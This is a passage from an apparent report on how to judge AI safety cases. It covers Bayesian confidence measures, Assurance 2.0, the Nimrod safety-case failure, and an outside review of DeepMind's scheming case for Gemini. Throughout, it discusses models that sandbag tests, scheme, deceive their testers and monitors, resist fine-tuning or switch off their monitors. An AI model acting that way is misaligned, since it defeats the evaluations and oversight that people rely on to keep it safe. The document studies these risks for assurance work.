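A reviewer who has read every reply still has to decide how much confidence the whole case deserves. That depends on how much evidence each reply adds and how much combined doubt the accepted objections create.

### How much a reply adds

Suppose a critic objects that a model may be able to hack into protected networks, and the developer replies that the model scored low on a hacking test. Using the figures from the earlier sandbagging example, the chance of a low score is 95% if the model lacks the ability and 50% if it has the ability but sometimes underperforms on purpose. A low score is therefore 1.9 times as likely in the first case as in the second.

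By Bayes' theorem, the reviewer should multiply the odds by this ratio. A reviewer who was 80% confident before the test had odds of 4 to 1:

odds after the test = 4 × 1.9 = 7.6
confidence after the test = 7.6 / (1 + 7.6) ≈ 88%

The reviewer held most of this confidence before the test. Further low scores cannot raise the ratio above 2, so confidence would stay below 89% however many tests the developer ran.

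Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, therefore distinguish confidence in a claim from the support that a piece of evidence gives it. They assess the support with confirmation measures, of which philosophers and statisticians have proposed many. For a claim C and evidence E, four of them give these values in the example, using natural logarithms:

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
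|---|---|---|
| Keynes | log [ P(C given E) / P(C) ] | 0.10 |
| Eells | P(C given E) − P(C) | 0.08 |
| Good | log [ P(E given C) / P(E given not C) ] | 0.64 |
| Kemeny and Oppenheim | [ P(E given C) − P(E given not C) ] / [ P(E given C) + P(E given not C) ] | 0.31 |

All four are zero when the evidence is irrelevant. They usually lead to similar verdicts, but the last two require the reviewer to estimate how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false, a step that is easy to overlook. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and only 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. Abraham Wald realised that the figures covered only planes that had survived. If planes hit in the engines rarely came back, the surviving planes would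 have few holes there, so the engines needed the armour.

A claim can also remain improbable despite strong evidence. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. A positive result is ten times as likely in someone with the disease as in someone without it, yet a person who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of having the disease. A reviewer therefore needs to know both how strong the evidence is and how probable the claim was beforehand.

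Further evidence adds most when it is unlikely given the earlier evidence alone but likely if the claim is also true. Another low score from the hacking model would add little, because the earlier scores already make it likely. Finding no trace of the ability in the model's internal workings could add much more. If that result is ten times as likely when the model lacks the ability as when it has the ability but underperforms on tests, the odds that the ability is absent rise from 7.6:1 to 76:1, and confidence rises from 88% to almost 99%.

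These calculations don't determine how much evidence is enough. Barrett and colleagues, who applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument about cyberattacks, point out that the framework has no threshold or guidance on how experts should arrive at the probabilities. The outside reviewers of the DeepMind case still found such measures useful for rating its evidence.

### Adding up the leftover doubts

Suppose a developer has accepted ten residual doubts, each with a 2% chance of defeating the top-level claim. If the doubts are independent, the chance that at least one of them defeats it is

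1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

The figure could be as low as 2% if the doubts always hold or fail together, or as high as 20% if no two can hold at once. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, use general limits of this kind, known as Fréchet bounds. For doubts with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

largest of the p's ≤ chance that at least one doubt holds ≤ sum of the p's (or 1, if the sum is larger)

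| Doubts of 2% each | All hold or fail together | Independent | No two can hold at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 18% | 20% |
| 30 | 2% | 45% | 60% |
| 100 | 2% | 87% | 100% (the sum reaches this at 50 doubts) |

The 2% result is less comforting than it looks. If ten doubts about a model's tests share one cause, such as the model deliberately underperforming, they are probably all false, but a single true doubt would mean the other nine are true as well, so the developer cannot rely on one test to make up for another.

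A defeated argument does not make the system dangerous, so Bloomfield and Rushby calculate the overall risk by combining the risk if the argument is correct with the risk if it is wrong:

overall risk = P(argument correct) × risk if correct + P(argument wrong) × risk if wrong

Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe is at most one in ten million if the safety argument is correct, as in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, and one in ten thousand if it is wrong. With an 18% chance that the argument is wrong, the overall yearly risk is about 1 in 55,000, or roughly 180 times the limit. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The stated limit is therefore a poor guide to the actual risk unless the leftover doubts are extremely small.

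Assurance 2.0 usually handles the total without numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby sort accepted doubts into grades:

- **Significant:** One such doubt exceeds the threshold of concern, so the developer cannot accept it.
- **Minor:** One is tolerable, but many might not be. For example, people may have to check warnings that an automated code analyser could not resolve, and ten such checks might be acceptable when a hundred would not.
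- **Manageable:** This is a class of minor doubts whose number and combined severity the developer has kept below the threshold.
- **Negligible:** Even many of them together don't matter, such as warnings about coding style.

A finished case may contain only manageable and negligible doubts. The grades prevent a developer from accepting a hundred doubts one at a time without considering the total, but someone still has to choose the threshold and judge which doubts belong together.

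Barrett and colleagues found it harder to grade a doubt about AI. Their example assumes that nobody can test a model for kinds of cyberattack that do not yet exist, so the developer relies on monitoring to detect new kinds after release. Someone then doubts that monitoring would detect them in time. To accept this doubt, the developer must assess how likely and how severe the missed attacks would be, but it relies on monitoring precisely because nobody can foresee those attacks. Barrett and colleagues suggest arguing instead that society could withstand such an attack, which would be a different safety argument with its own objections.

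Any total also leaves out the objections nobody has listed. In their 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby derive an upper limit on the chance that a claim is false by adding up the residual doubts about its evidence and reasoning. The limit holds only if the developer has identified all these doubts. A developer who stops searching early will calculate a lower total than one who searches the same system thoroughly.

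### Why Assurance 2.0 checks the logic first

Assurance 2.0 calculates probabilities only after reviewers have judged a case logically sound, with every objection refuted or accepted. Otherwise a high average could hide a fatal weakness. If 19 supporting claims have 99% confidence and a twentieth has 5%, the average is still 94%, but the case fails if its conclusion needs all 20.

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined twelve methods for calculating confidence. Where they could, they reproduced the inventors' example and then changed the inputs to see whether the output remained plausible. They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve, in which the method gave an implausible result. Only two methods came with any empirical assessment, and most inventors had simply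 presented an example with a reasonable-looking answer.

One of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples concerns whether a list is complete, which matters for any list of objections. The argument is that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. In the original example, confidence that the list is complete is 85%, and the method gives 89.5% confidence that the system is safe. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence that it was complete to 0.01%, so that the list was almost certainly missing a hazard, the method still gave 86.4% confidence in safety.

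Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers using Assurance 2.0 would have rejected that case before anyone calculated a probability. Their own formula multiplies confidence in the rest of the argument by confidence in the list, so it would have given 0.009%. The reply answers the extreme examples well, but it is less helpful when reviewers accept a supporting claim with only moderate confidence, because the result then depends on how the calculation combines that claim with the others.

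### The 2025 method and its critics

In their earlier method, Bloomfield and Rushby usually multiplied the confidence in each supporting claim. They found that this gave large arguments low scores even when the arguments were good. If each step rests on four claims and every claim at the bottom level has 99% confidence, confidence falls to 96% after one level, 85% after two, 52% after three and 7% after four. In their 2025 report, they therefore choose a formula according to how the supporting claims relate to one another. The table shows their results for three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

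| Relationship between the three claims | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|
| All are needed, and nothing is known about how they are related | At least 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | 61% |
| All are needed, and each makes the next more likely | 76% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the problem | 85% |
| The strongest covers everything the others cover | 90% |
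| Each is an independent reason for the same conclusion | 99.7% |

The same three inputs can therefore give anything from 55% to 99.7%. The 99.7% result depends on independence, which is hard to establish for AI. Suppose the three arguments that Anthropic had hoped to make against sabotage, from inability, intentions and monitoring, each deserved 80% confidence. If they were independent, the combined confidence would be 99.2%. But a model skilled enough to deceive its testers might also deceive its monitors. If the arguments always failed together, the combined confidence would be only 80%.

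Two of the formulas give questionable results. In one example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from another and 10% from everything else, and confidence that the system handles them is 90%, 95% and 80% respectively. A weighted average gives 90.5%. But if "the system is safe" means that it handles all three, the probability that it is safe cannot exceed 80%, the lowest of the three figures. The average is a reasonable estimate of how much of the concern the developer has dealt with, but not of the probability that the system is safe.

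In the other example, software testing gives 95% confidence in a claim and an independent analysis of the code gives 90%. Together they give 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by their 90% confidence that the two are independent and get 89.5%, which is lower than the confidence from testing alone. The multiplication treats the evidence as worthless if the two sources overlap, although testing would still support the claim.

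The new method doesn't raise confidence in the case that Barrett and colleagues studied. They examined a small part of the argument about cyberattacks, the claim that the developer would detect a new kind of attack and take its AI system offline within seven days. This requires detecting the attack, revising the safety case and then shutting the system down. Multiplying illustrative confidences of 48%, 81% and 56% in these steps gives about 22%. Bloomfield and Rushby reconsidered the example in 2025 and concluded that multiplication is correct here, because each step depends on the one before. Barrett and colleagues calculated that even 95% confidence in this part would require about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components. They doubted that anyone could justify such figures for predictions about how a company will behave.

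### Whether to use numbers at all

Supporters of numerical confidence estimates point out that words can mislead too. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. Critics can point to the Challenger space shuttle, where engineers were worried about rubber seals in cold weather but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that did not reflect this uncertainty. Bloomfield and Rushby give both examples and recommend using the numbers mainly to compare arguments and find weak points.

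Practitioners are mostly sceptical of numerical methods. Barrett and colleagues report that Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people, of whom 13 had a negative view of these methods, one had a positive view, and the rest had no clear opinion.

One alternative is to record uncertainty separately. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, divide opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r pieces of evidence for a claim and s against it, their usual formulas are:

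belief = r / (r + s + 2)
disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

One result for a claim and one against it give an uncertainty of 0.5, while 49 on each side give 0.02. A single probability would be 50% in both cases and wouldn't show that only the second estimate rests on much evidence. But to use the formulas, someone has to decide what counts as a separate piece of evidence. A hundred low scores from a model that may be underperforming should not reduce uncertainty as much as a hundred independent results.

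Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, offer another alternative that avoids numbers. They classify each claim as true, false or uncertain. To call a claim true or false, a reviewer needs consistent evidence, an uncontroversial interpretation, a trustworthy source and a sound method. If the justification for a step is uncertain or false, its conclusion is uncertain, however good the supporting evidence. In their example, software finds as many cracks in photographs as human experts do. Experts might find more cracks by inspecting the structure itself, so the claim that the software matches them remains uncertain.

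This seems a better default for AI safety cases, because it prevents strong results in one area from hiding an unresolved objection in another. It also requires someone without a conflict of interest to verify a developer's tests of its own model. But it doesn't distinguish a slight doubt from a serious one, and Hafver and colleagues have not yet tried it on real cases.

### Language models as a panel of forecasters

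Every numerical method needs someone to supply the initial probabilities. The Delphi method is one established way to get them. Experts make separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Barrett and colleagues tried replacing the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They assigned the copies 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst, and ran up to five rounds, stopping early if the estimates converged.

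They first tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. People had posted the questions after the model's training data ended, and the answers were now known. On this set, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than the human forecasters', meaning they more closely matched how often the events happened. The panel also tended to disagree more on questions it got wrong, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

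Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight objections to the argument about cyberattacks. The panel gave seven of them a 62% to 73% chance of being correct, including the objections that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down and that serious attacks may remain undisclosed. It gave a 19% chance to the objection that models scheme and resist the fine-tuning meant to reveal their abilities. When the team repeated the exercise ten times, the estimates typically varied by 4 to 7 percentage points.

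This consistency shows that the procedure is repeatable, but it doesn't show that the answers are right. Nobody knows the correct probabilities for the eight objections, and some objections are too vague to have a clear answer. For example, "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed" is true if even one serious attack might stay undisclosed. Success on dated questions about world events is weak evidence of success on questions like these. The 50 panellists were also copies of one model, so they were no more independent of one another than repeated runs of a model that searches for objections.

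The estimates are more useful for deciding what to investigate than for deciding whether to release a system, because Barrett and colleagues expected further work on the case to resolve or reduce most of the objections. Taken at face value, the estimates would severely undermine the case. If one objection has a 73% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one of the eight is correct is at least 73%, and it would be over 99.9% if the objections were independent.

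### What standard is realistic

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in early 2025 that AI companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases for systems that outperform top human experts at almost all intellectual work, if those systems arrive soon. Greenblatt uses the term for auditable arguments that a company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe is very low, for example below 0.25% over the company's lifetime. If a company built such a system within four years, Greenblatt put its chance of producing a high-assurance case at less than 20%.

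The argument has two technical parts. A company would need to protect its model from theft by the most capable governments, which Greenblatt thought no company could do in time without crippling costs. It would also need to show that the risk from scheming was very low. Even if all the evidence were favourable, which Greenblatt considered only about 15% likely, the probability of scheming might fall only to around 3%. The company would then need a further twelvefold reduction to reach 0.25%. Close monitoring and restrictions might provide part of that, but Greenblatt thought there was about a 40% chance that achieving even a tenfold reduction this way would be impractical.

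Greenblatt also distinguishes an 80% chance that a model is safe from an 80% chance that its developers can show it is safe. A model may be harmless even if its developers lack the evidence to be sure. The hacking test, for example, could never raise confidence above 89%.

Greenblatt expects companies to keep developing AI without such a case, because a company that paused for several years would no longer be among the leading developers. Greenblatt also thinks a relatively responsible company often should continue, since it could use its systems to reduce the risks that others create. That second claim is the most contestable part of the argument because, as Greenblatt acknowledges, every company can consider itself the responsible one. If they all continue for that reason, none of them will have shown that its system is safe.

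One reply is that earlier AI systems could speed up safety research. Greenblatt optimistically estimates that they might add the equivalent of six years of work, but about five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need safety cases themselves. Another reply is that governments could impose a pause or companies could agree to one. Greenblatt considered this unlikely without clear evidence of danger, but that political forecast could change faster than the technical difficulties.

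Companies could also aim for a less demanding standard, such as a 5% risk. Greenblatt thinks this is more achievable, but would treat the work as risk assessment, since companies would probably proceed whatever the result. Anthropic's risk reports are close to this approach. They can inform a decision, but a report that accurately estimates a high risk may give no reason to think the system is safe enough.

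Aviation suggests relying on a limited initial case and then on experience. In their 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby show how this could work. Let P be the confidence that a system has no dangerous fault, and f the chance that a faulty system fails on any one use. Then:

chance of n uses without failure = P + (1 − P)(1 − f)ⁿ

If P is 90%, the result never falls below 90%, no matter how many uses there are. Successful use then gives reason to think f is small. A regulator could approve a few aircraft for six months and use their record to justify a larger fleet for the next six months.

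The four-month limit on the DeepMind case would allow a similar approach, but the calculation assumes that past uses resemble future ones. A scheming model might behave well until it had an opportunity to do serious harm, so months of good behaviour would be weak evidence about what it would do then. Developers also replace models often, and one model's record may not apply to the next. Even without these problems, a 90% chance of avoiding disaster is far below the standard Greenblatt describes.

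## How a list of replies can hide gaps

An estimate of confidence depends on how well the reviewer has judged the replies behind it, and a reply can look better in a table than beside the original objection. Six patterns are worth checking for, and all of them can arise without dishonesty. For example, an engineer can accidentally weaken an objection by shortening it to fit a table cell. The examples are invented and concern one company that wants an AI agent to edit its software while engineers review the changes.

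### Six patterns to look for

A list of replies can hide a gap by recording an objection in a weaker form than the critic gave it. For example, a critic might complain that engineers approve the agent's changes after a few seconds, because the agent produces thousands a week. The list records this as "Engineers may not review the agent's code", and the company replies that its logs show an engineer's approval for every change. The reply is true, but the critic never disputed that engineers approve every change. If the company keeps the critic's original wording, a reviewer can easily check whether the critic would accept the list's version as fair.

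A developer sometimes answers an objection by narrowing a claim but leaves the conclusion as broad as before. Suppose a critic points out that nobody tested the agent with internet access, and the company replies that its claim covers only agents without it. Narrowing the claim is legitimate, but the overall conclusion is still that every team can use the agent safely, and some teams connect theirs to the internet. Whenever a reply narrows a claim, the reviewer should check which conclusions relied on the broader version.

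A reply may also describe something that doesn't exist yet. For example, the company answers the objection that the agent could switch off its monitor by saying that a second monitor will arrive in the spring, and it marks the objection "mitigated". A reviewer still needs to know what protects the system today. Written procedures can have a similar weakness, because staff may not follow them. The Ministry of Defence's manual on safety cases for military aircraft, *MASSC Issue 3*, therefore calls for evidence of activities as well as documents. Logbooks can show that aircrew have flown recently enough, for example, but only if someone keeps them up to date, so the case also needs evidence that supervisors check them every month.

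In the manual's example, the same logbooks also support a claim about instructors' qualifications. The manual tells writers to identify evidence that supports several claims. Such evidence is easier to spot in a diagram than in a table with one row per objection. If eleven of the company's replies cite the same test of the monitor, a mistake in that test would reopen all eleven objections. Sorting the table's rows by evidence makes this shared dependence visible, and the reviewer can then ask how many replies would fail without each piece of evidence.

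An entry can change from "open" to "closed" with only a note such as "discussed with team" to explain it. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, the judge Charles Haddon-Cave (2017) relays a related example from the safety engineer Tim Kelly. A diagram includes the claim that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated, with a reference to a log, but the argument for mitigation is less straightforward than the diagram suggests. For any closed entry, the reviewer should ask what the company learned or changed between opening and closing it.

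A serious objection can also get lost among trivial ones. Suppose the company's list has 40 objections, and it has closed 39 about matters such as log formats and error messages. The one still open is that the agent might be able to edit the software that monitors it. The company could accurately report that it has closed 97.5% of the objections, but a reviewer would learn almost nothing about safety from that figure. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases similarly gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. It helps to ask which objection would do the most damage if it were right, and then check how much of the document deals with it.

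### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and collected in a compartment where a very hot duct ignited it. Design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989 had created the danger.

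The ministry had commissioned a safety case to find such dangers. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a ministry project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the duct, had both labels. For many of the unresolved hazards, the company only vaguely recommended further work.

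A careful reader of BAE Systems' reports could have seen how much was unfinished. But at handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had completed the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. Haddon-Cave found that the project team had not read the reports carefully and that QinetiQ had signed off the work without reading any of them. In the 2017 speech, he recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session.

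In November 2004, a hot duct of the same kind ruptured on another Nimrod, which should have been a warning. The project team nevertheless changed H73, the most dangerous entry on the list, from unresolved to "Tolerable" without evidence that justified the change. Haddon-Cave called the basis for the rating "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic". The team's leader later told the inquest that an explosion in the compartment was graded "improbable", Army Technology reported.

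Most of the people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The engineers and aircrew at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The review recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", to emphasise that they are meant to manage risk, not assume safety. Haddon-Cave said in December 2009 that the ministry had accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations. He still considers safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly.

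### Fallacies in real safety arguments

Careful reading would have exposed the unfinished work on the Nimrod, but other gaps are in the reasoning itself. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, had two reviewers search three real safety cases for fallacies. The cases covered reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, treating Europe's airspace as a single system (a preliminary study), and storing radioactive waste in a Swiss clay formation. The reviewers worked separately, then agreed on which of their findings were fallacies.

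| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between aircraft | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Single European airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Radioactive waste | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The 29 problems are less varied than the total implies, because 15 are instances of the same faulty inference. The most common fault in that safety case was evidence that did not support the claim above it. For example, the argument used four premises to support the claim that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three of them were only that someone had specified parts of the training, which doesn't show that the training was any good.

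The argument in the single-airspace case was that the whole airspace was safe because each region was safe. It did not cover what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft to a controller in the next. In the waste case, a panel of experts chose which uncertain scenarios to analyse. Greenwell and colleagues recommended that the case also mention some of the scenarios the panel rejected and give the panel's reasons for rejecting them. Developers could do the same for objections they decide to leave off a list, so that reviewers can challenge the decision.

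This was a small study. The reviewers examined only nine pages of one aviation case and two pages of the other. They were not experts in air traffic or nuclear waste, and the team chose cases that outsiders could follow. The counts show that real safety cases contain fallacies, but not how common fallacies are across an industry or whether any of the three systems was unsafe. The reviewers' findings overlapped little, which suggests that a single reader would miss many of the problems.

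The team then compiled a checklist of 33 fallacies. One is arguing from ignorance, as when a writer concludes that there are no other hazards because nobody has evidence of any. That inference is acceptable only if people have searched thoroughly for such evidence. The team left out the straw man, the fallacy of attacking a weaker version of an opponent's view, because it assumed that safety arguments contain no deliberate deception. It also left out fallacies about refutation because it believed that refutations seldom appear in safety cases. A reply list consists largely of refutations, so a reviewer who used only this checklist would find no entry that covers the company's reply about engineers' approvals.

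### Leveson's critique and confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes or wants to show, and to interpret unclear evidence as supporting it. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe, a purpose she thinks invites this bias. She added in a 2014 message to a mailing list for safety engineers that reviewers suffer from the bias as much as writers do, and that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect.

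Leveson prefers prescriptive rules, which draw on past experience to tell developers what they must do. In another message, she argues that a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because the developer does not select which information to give the regulator. This seems too strong, since engineers who follow a prescribed hazard analysis still have to judge what could go wrong and how likely it is. Peter Ladkin, another participant in the discussion, asked why confirmation bias did not cause serious problems among the people who certify civil aircraft.

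Some supporters of safety cases accept much of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, consider confirmation bias a credible concern and call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. They reject other objections because these rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only produce safety cases at the end of development. That idea is closer to the truth for AI, where developers make their case mostly at release, as Feakins and colleagues complain. By then, a company has paid for the system and has a strong incentive to conclude that it is safe.

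Andrew Rae, who also supports safety cases, replied to Leveson in the same 2014 discussion. Rae saw no reason for a properly made safety case to be worse than prescriptive rules, because someone still has to show that the rules suit the system. But Rae doubted that any industry, except possibly rail, consistently made safety cases properly. Rae wrote that if a car is very safe below 40 miles per hour but everyone drives it at 50, one eventually has to stop calling it a safe car.

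Bloomfield and Rushby recommend deliberately searching for defeaters. This should help, but it does not remove the problem, because the people who hope the system is safe may also word the objections and decide when a reply is good enough. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Rae proposed testing how this bias affects reviewers, for example by leading some of them to expect a safe system and comparing how many weaknesses each group finds.

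### Why answered objections persuade

Research on persuasion suggests another reason for caution. PsyBlog's *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive* describes Daniel O'Keefe's meta-analysis of 107 studies with 20,111 participants. The studies compared one-sided messages with two-sided messages, which also mention opposing arguments. On topics other than advertising, people found two-sided messages that refuted the opposing arguments more credible and more persuasive than one-sided messages. Two-sided messages that only mentioned the opposing arguments were less persuasive than one-sided messages.

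Mike Allen's meta-analyses found the same order. Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990), in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, then tested it in an experiment with 17 messages, with consistent results:

```
most persuasive     raises objections and refutes them
                    does not mention objections
least persuasive    raises objections without refuting them
```

A list of replies has the form that was most persuasive in these studies, so it may increase readers' trust before they have checked any of the replies. This is an inference, because the studies were not about safety cases and compared kinds of message rather than good and bad refutations. The form of a message also tends to have only a small effect, and expert reviewers may be harder to sway than ordinary readers.

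The results nevertheless suggest a bad incentive. A developer who admits it cannot answer an objection may persuade fewer people than one who never mentions it, and both may persuade fewer than one who writes a weak reply. Reviewers can reduce the effect by reading the objections first, with the replies hidden, and writing down what evidence would answer each one.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

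Reviewers usually look for a particular false or unsupported step. In 2020, the AI safety researchers Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a way this approach can fail, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. They were studying debate, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. A dishonest debater can support a false conclusion with many smaller claims that all look plausible. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false, and therefore that at least one of the smaller claims is false, but not be able to tell which.

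For example, quick tests can show that a very large number is not prime without revealing any of its factors. Suppose someone argues that such a number is prime by dividing the possible factors into a million ranges and claiming that each range contains no actual factors. At least one of the million claims must be false, but finding it means finding a factor, which could take far too long. A judge who checks a few ranges will probably pick ones for which the claim is true.

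A critic of a long safety case might have good evidence against its conclusion, such as a separate and far higher estimate of the risk, and still be unable to say which step is wrong. If an argument has 1,000 independent steps and each deserves 99.9% confidence, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%, although no single step looks doubtful. If the reply list covers only objections to particular steps, it leaves out this critic's objection. The developer should have to explain why its estimate differs from the critic's, even if every step of its own argument has survived review.

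Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution for AI debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each a probability, so it can express doubt about the whole set without identifying the false one. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, an honest debater can win without needing much more computation than its opponent. One condition is that the argument is stable, meaning that tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not change the conclusion. A safety argument that needs each of 1,000 steps to be almost certain may fail this condition.

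### Coherent cases that nobody understands

A well-made safety case used to be good evidence that its writers understood the system. Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that this may no longer be true. AI tools can now produce documents that look coherent even if no person understands the reasoning, and companies are under pressure to review them quickly. A developer could have a language model write both the objections and the replies, and get a consistent list that nobody at the company could defend.

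Regulators had a version of this problem before AI could write safety cases. Leveson describes a European regulator who accepted calculations of accident probability because the systems had become too complex for regulators to understand in detail. When Leveson asked how regulators could know the calculations were even reasonable, the regulator had no answer.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose that developers document why their understanding is sufficient. Developers would show that the safety argument is coherent, that it rests on facts, and that its simplifications are accurate enough for the decision. They would also compare the argument with outside sources and explain any disagreement. An AI-written case might pass the coherence test, since AI tools are good at writing coherently, and still fail the others.

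The decision-maker would then write a short statement arguing that they understand enough to make the decision. They would have to show that they can explain the case, reason with it, predict its consequences, challenge it and revise it. They would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. For a list of replies, a reviewer could pick one and ask the decision-maker which parts of the case would fail if that reply were wrong. The people who signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports could not have answered that question.

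The method is at an early stage. The researchers tried it on RobotCorp, their fictional robotics company, by playing the roles themselves. They designed tests of the decision-maker's understanding, but nobody has taken them, so it is unclear how well they would distinguish real understanding from a rehearsed summary. The tests could be useful even if everyone fails them, because the company would learn that it was about to deploy a system based on an argument none of its decision-makers could follow.

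## An outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case

DeepMind published objections to its own safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in April 2026 Barrett and colleagues published the results of an outside review that looked for more. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months. They knew safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, though some had never worked on a safety case before. They used Assurance 2.0, and Robin Bloomfield, one of its two inventors, co-wrote the paper. DeepMind explained what it meant by the top-level claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers worked from public documents.

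### From first readings to a list of defeaters

The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, to avoid influencing one another. Together, these notes contained many of the problems that the team later worked out in detail. When the reviewers returned to the notes at the end, they found a few points they had never developed, including that the case covers whether Gemini can scheme but not whether it tends to, and that a model might be only partly able to scheme.

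Two reviewers then went through the argument line by line. Each took one branch, looked for defeaters at every step, and criticised the other's work. Barrett and colleagues list 20 defeaters, of which DeepMind had already noted ten. (DeepMind's own list comes to nine because it counts the doubt about misleadingly low scores once, while the reviewers count it for each set of tests.)

| Part of the case | Already noted by DeepMind | New |
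|---|---|---|
| The top-level claim | 0 | 1 |
| The premise that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness | 0 | 5 |
| The comparison with employees, which supports the need for stealth | 5 | 1 |
| The tests | 5 | 3 |

Four of the five new objections in the second row concern the claim that scheming requires situational awareness, to which DeepMind had listed no objections. DeepMind had cited expert consensus for the claim, but the reviewers found that only two of the cited works addressed it. One, by Ajeya Cotra, supports the idea that deliberate scheming requires some situational awareness, without specifying how much. The other, by Richard Ngo and colleagues, also describes alignment failures that require no situational awareness.

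The reviewers recommended that DeepMind show that Gemini lacks both abilities, instead of at least one. With H for severe harm, S for stealth and A for situational awareness, the change is:

```
DeepMind:    H → (S and A)    so it is enough to show: not S, or not A
Reviewers:   H → (S or A)     so DeepMind must show:   not S, and not A
```

The reviewers' first premise is easier to defend, but their version needs good results from both sets of tests. It also fails for any harm that requires neither ability, such as the cloud outage in their own coding agent example.

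Because the two reviewers took different branches, nobody can use the overlap between their searches to estimate how many defeaters both missed.

### What the case left undefined

DeepMind's paper does not define the "severe harm" in its top-level claim. Shah and colleagues, in another DeepMind paper from 2025, describe it as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leave society to set the exact threshold. They exclude any harm that happens regularly, such as a fatal car crash. The reviewers replied that society has not agreed on a threshold, so DeepMind has to say what scale of harm its claim covers. For their own work, they drew on New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, and on British government guidance. They counted a single incident as severe if it caused more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

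It was also unclear what system the claim covered. "The model" could mean Gemini alone, or Gemini with the tools, memory and other software that let it work as an agent. "Internal deployment" could mean use within DeepMind, or use by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, who run products such as Android and Google Cloud. The reviewers wrote their own description of the system, listing eleven components, and said DeepMind had tested only one, the language model itself. This seems overstated, because Gemini ran as an agent on a Linux computer in the situational-awareness tests, and elsewhere the reviewers say only that the tests "mainly" examined the base model.

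The wording of the claim varied too. DeepMind's abstract describes the models as "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming, whereas the argument diagram uses "could not" and omits scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind chose the broader wording on purpose because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

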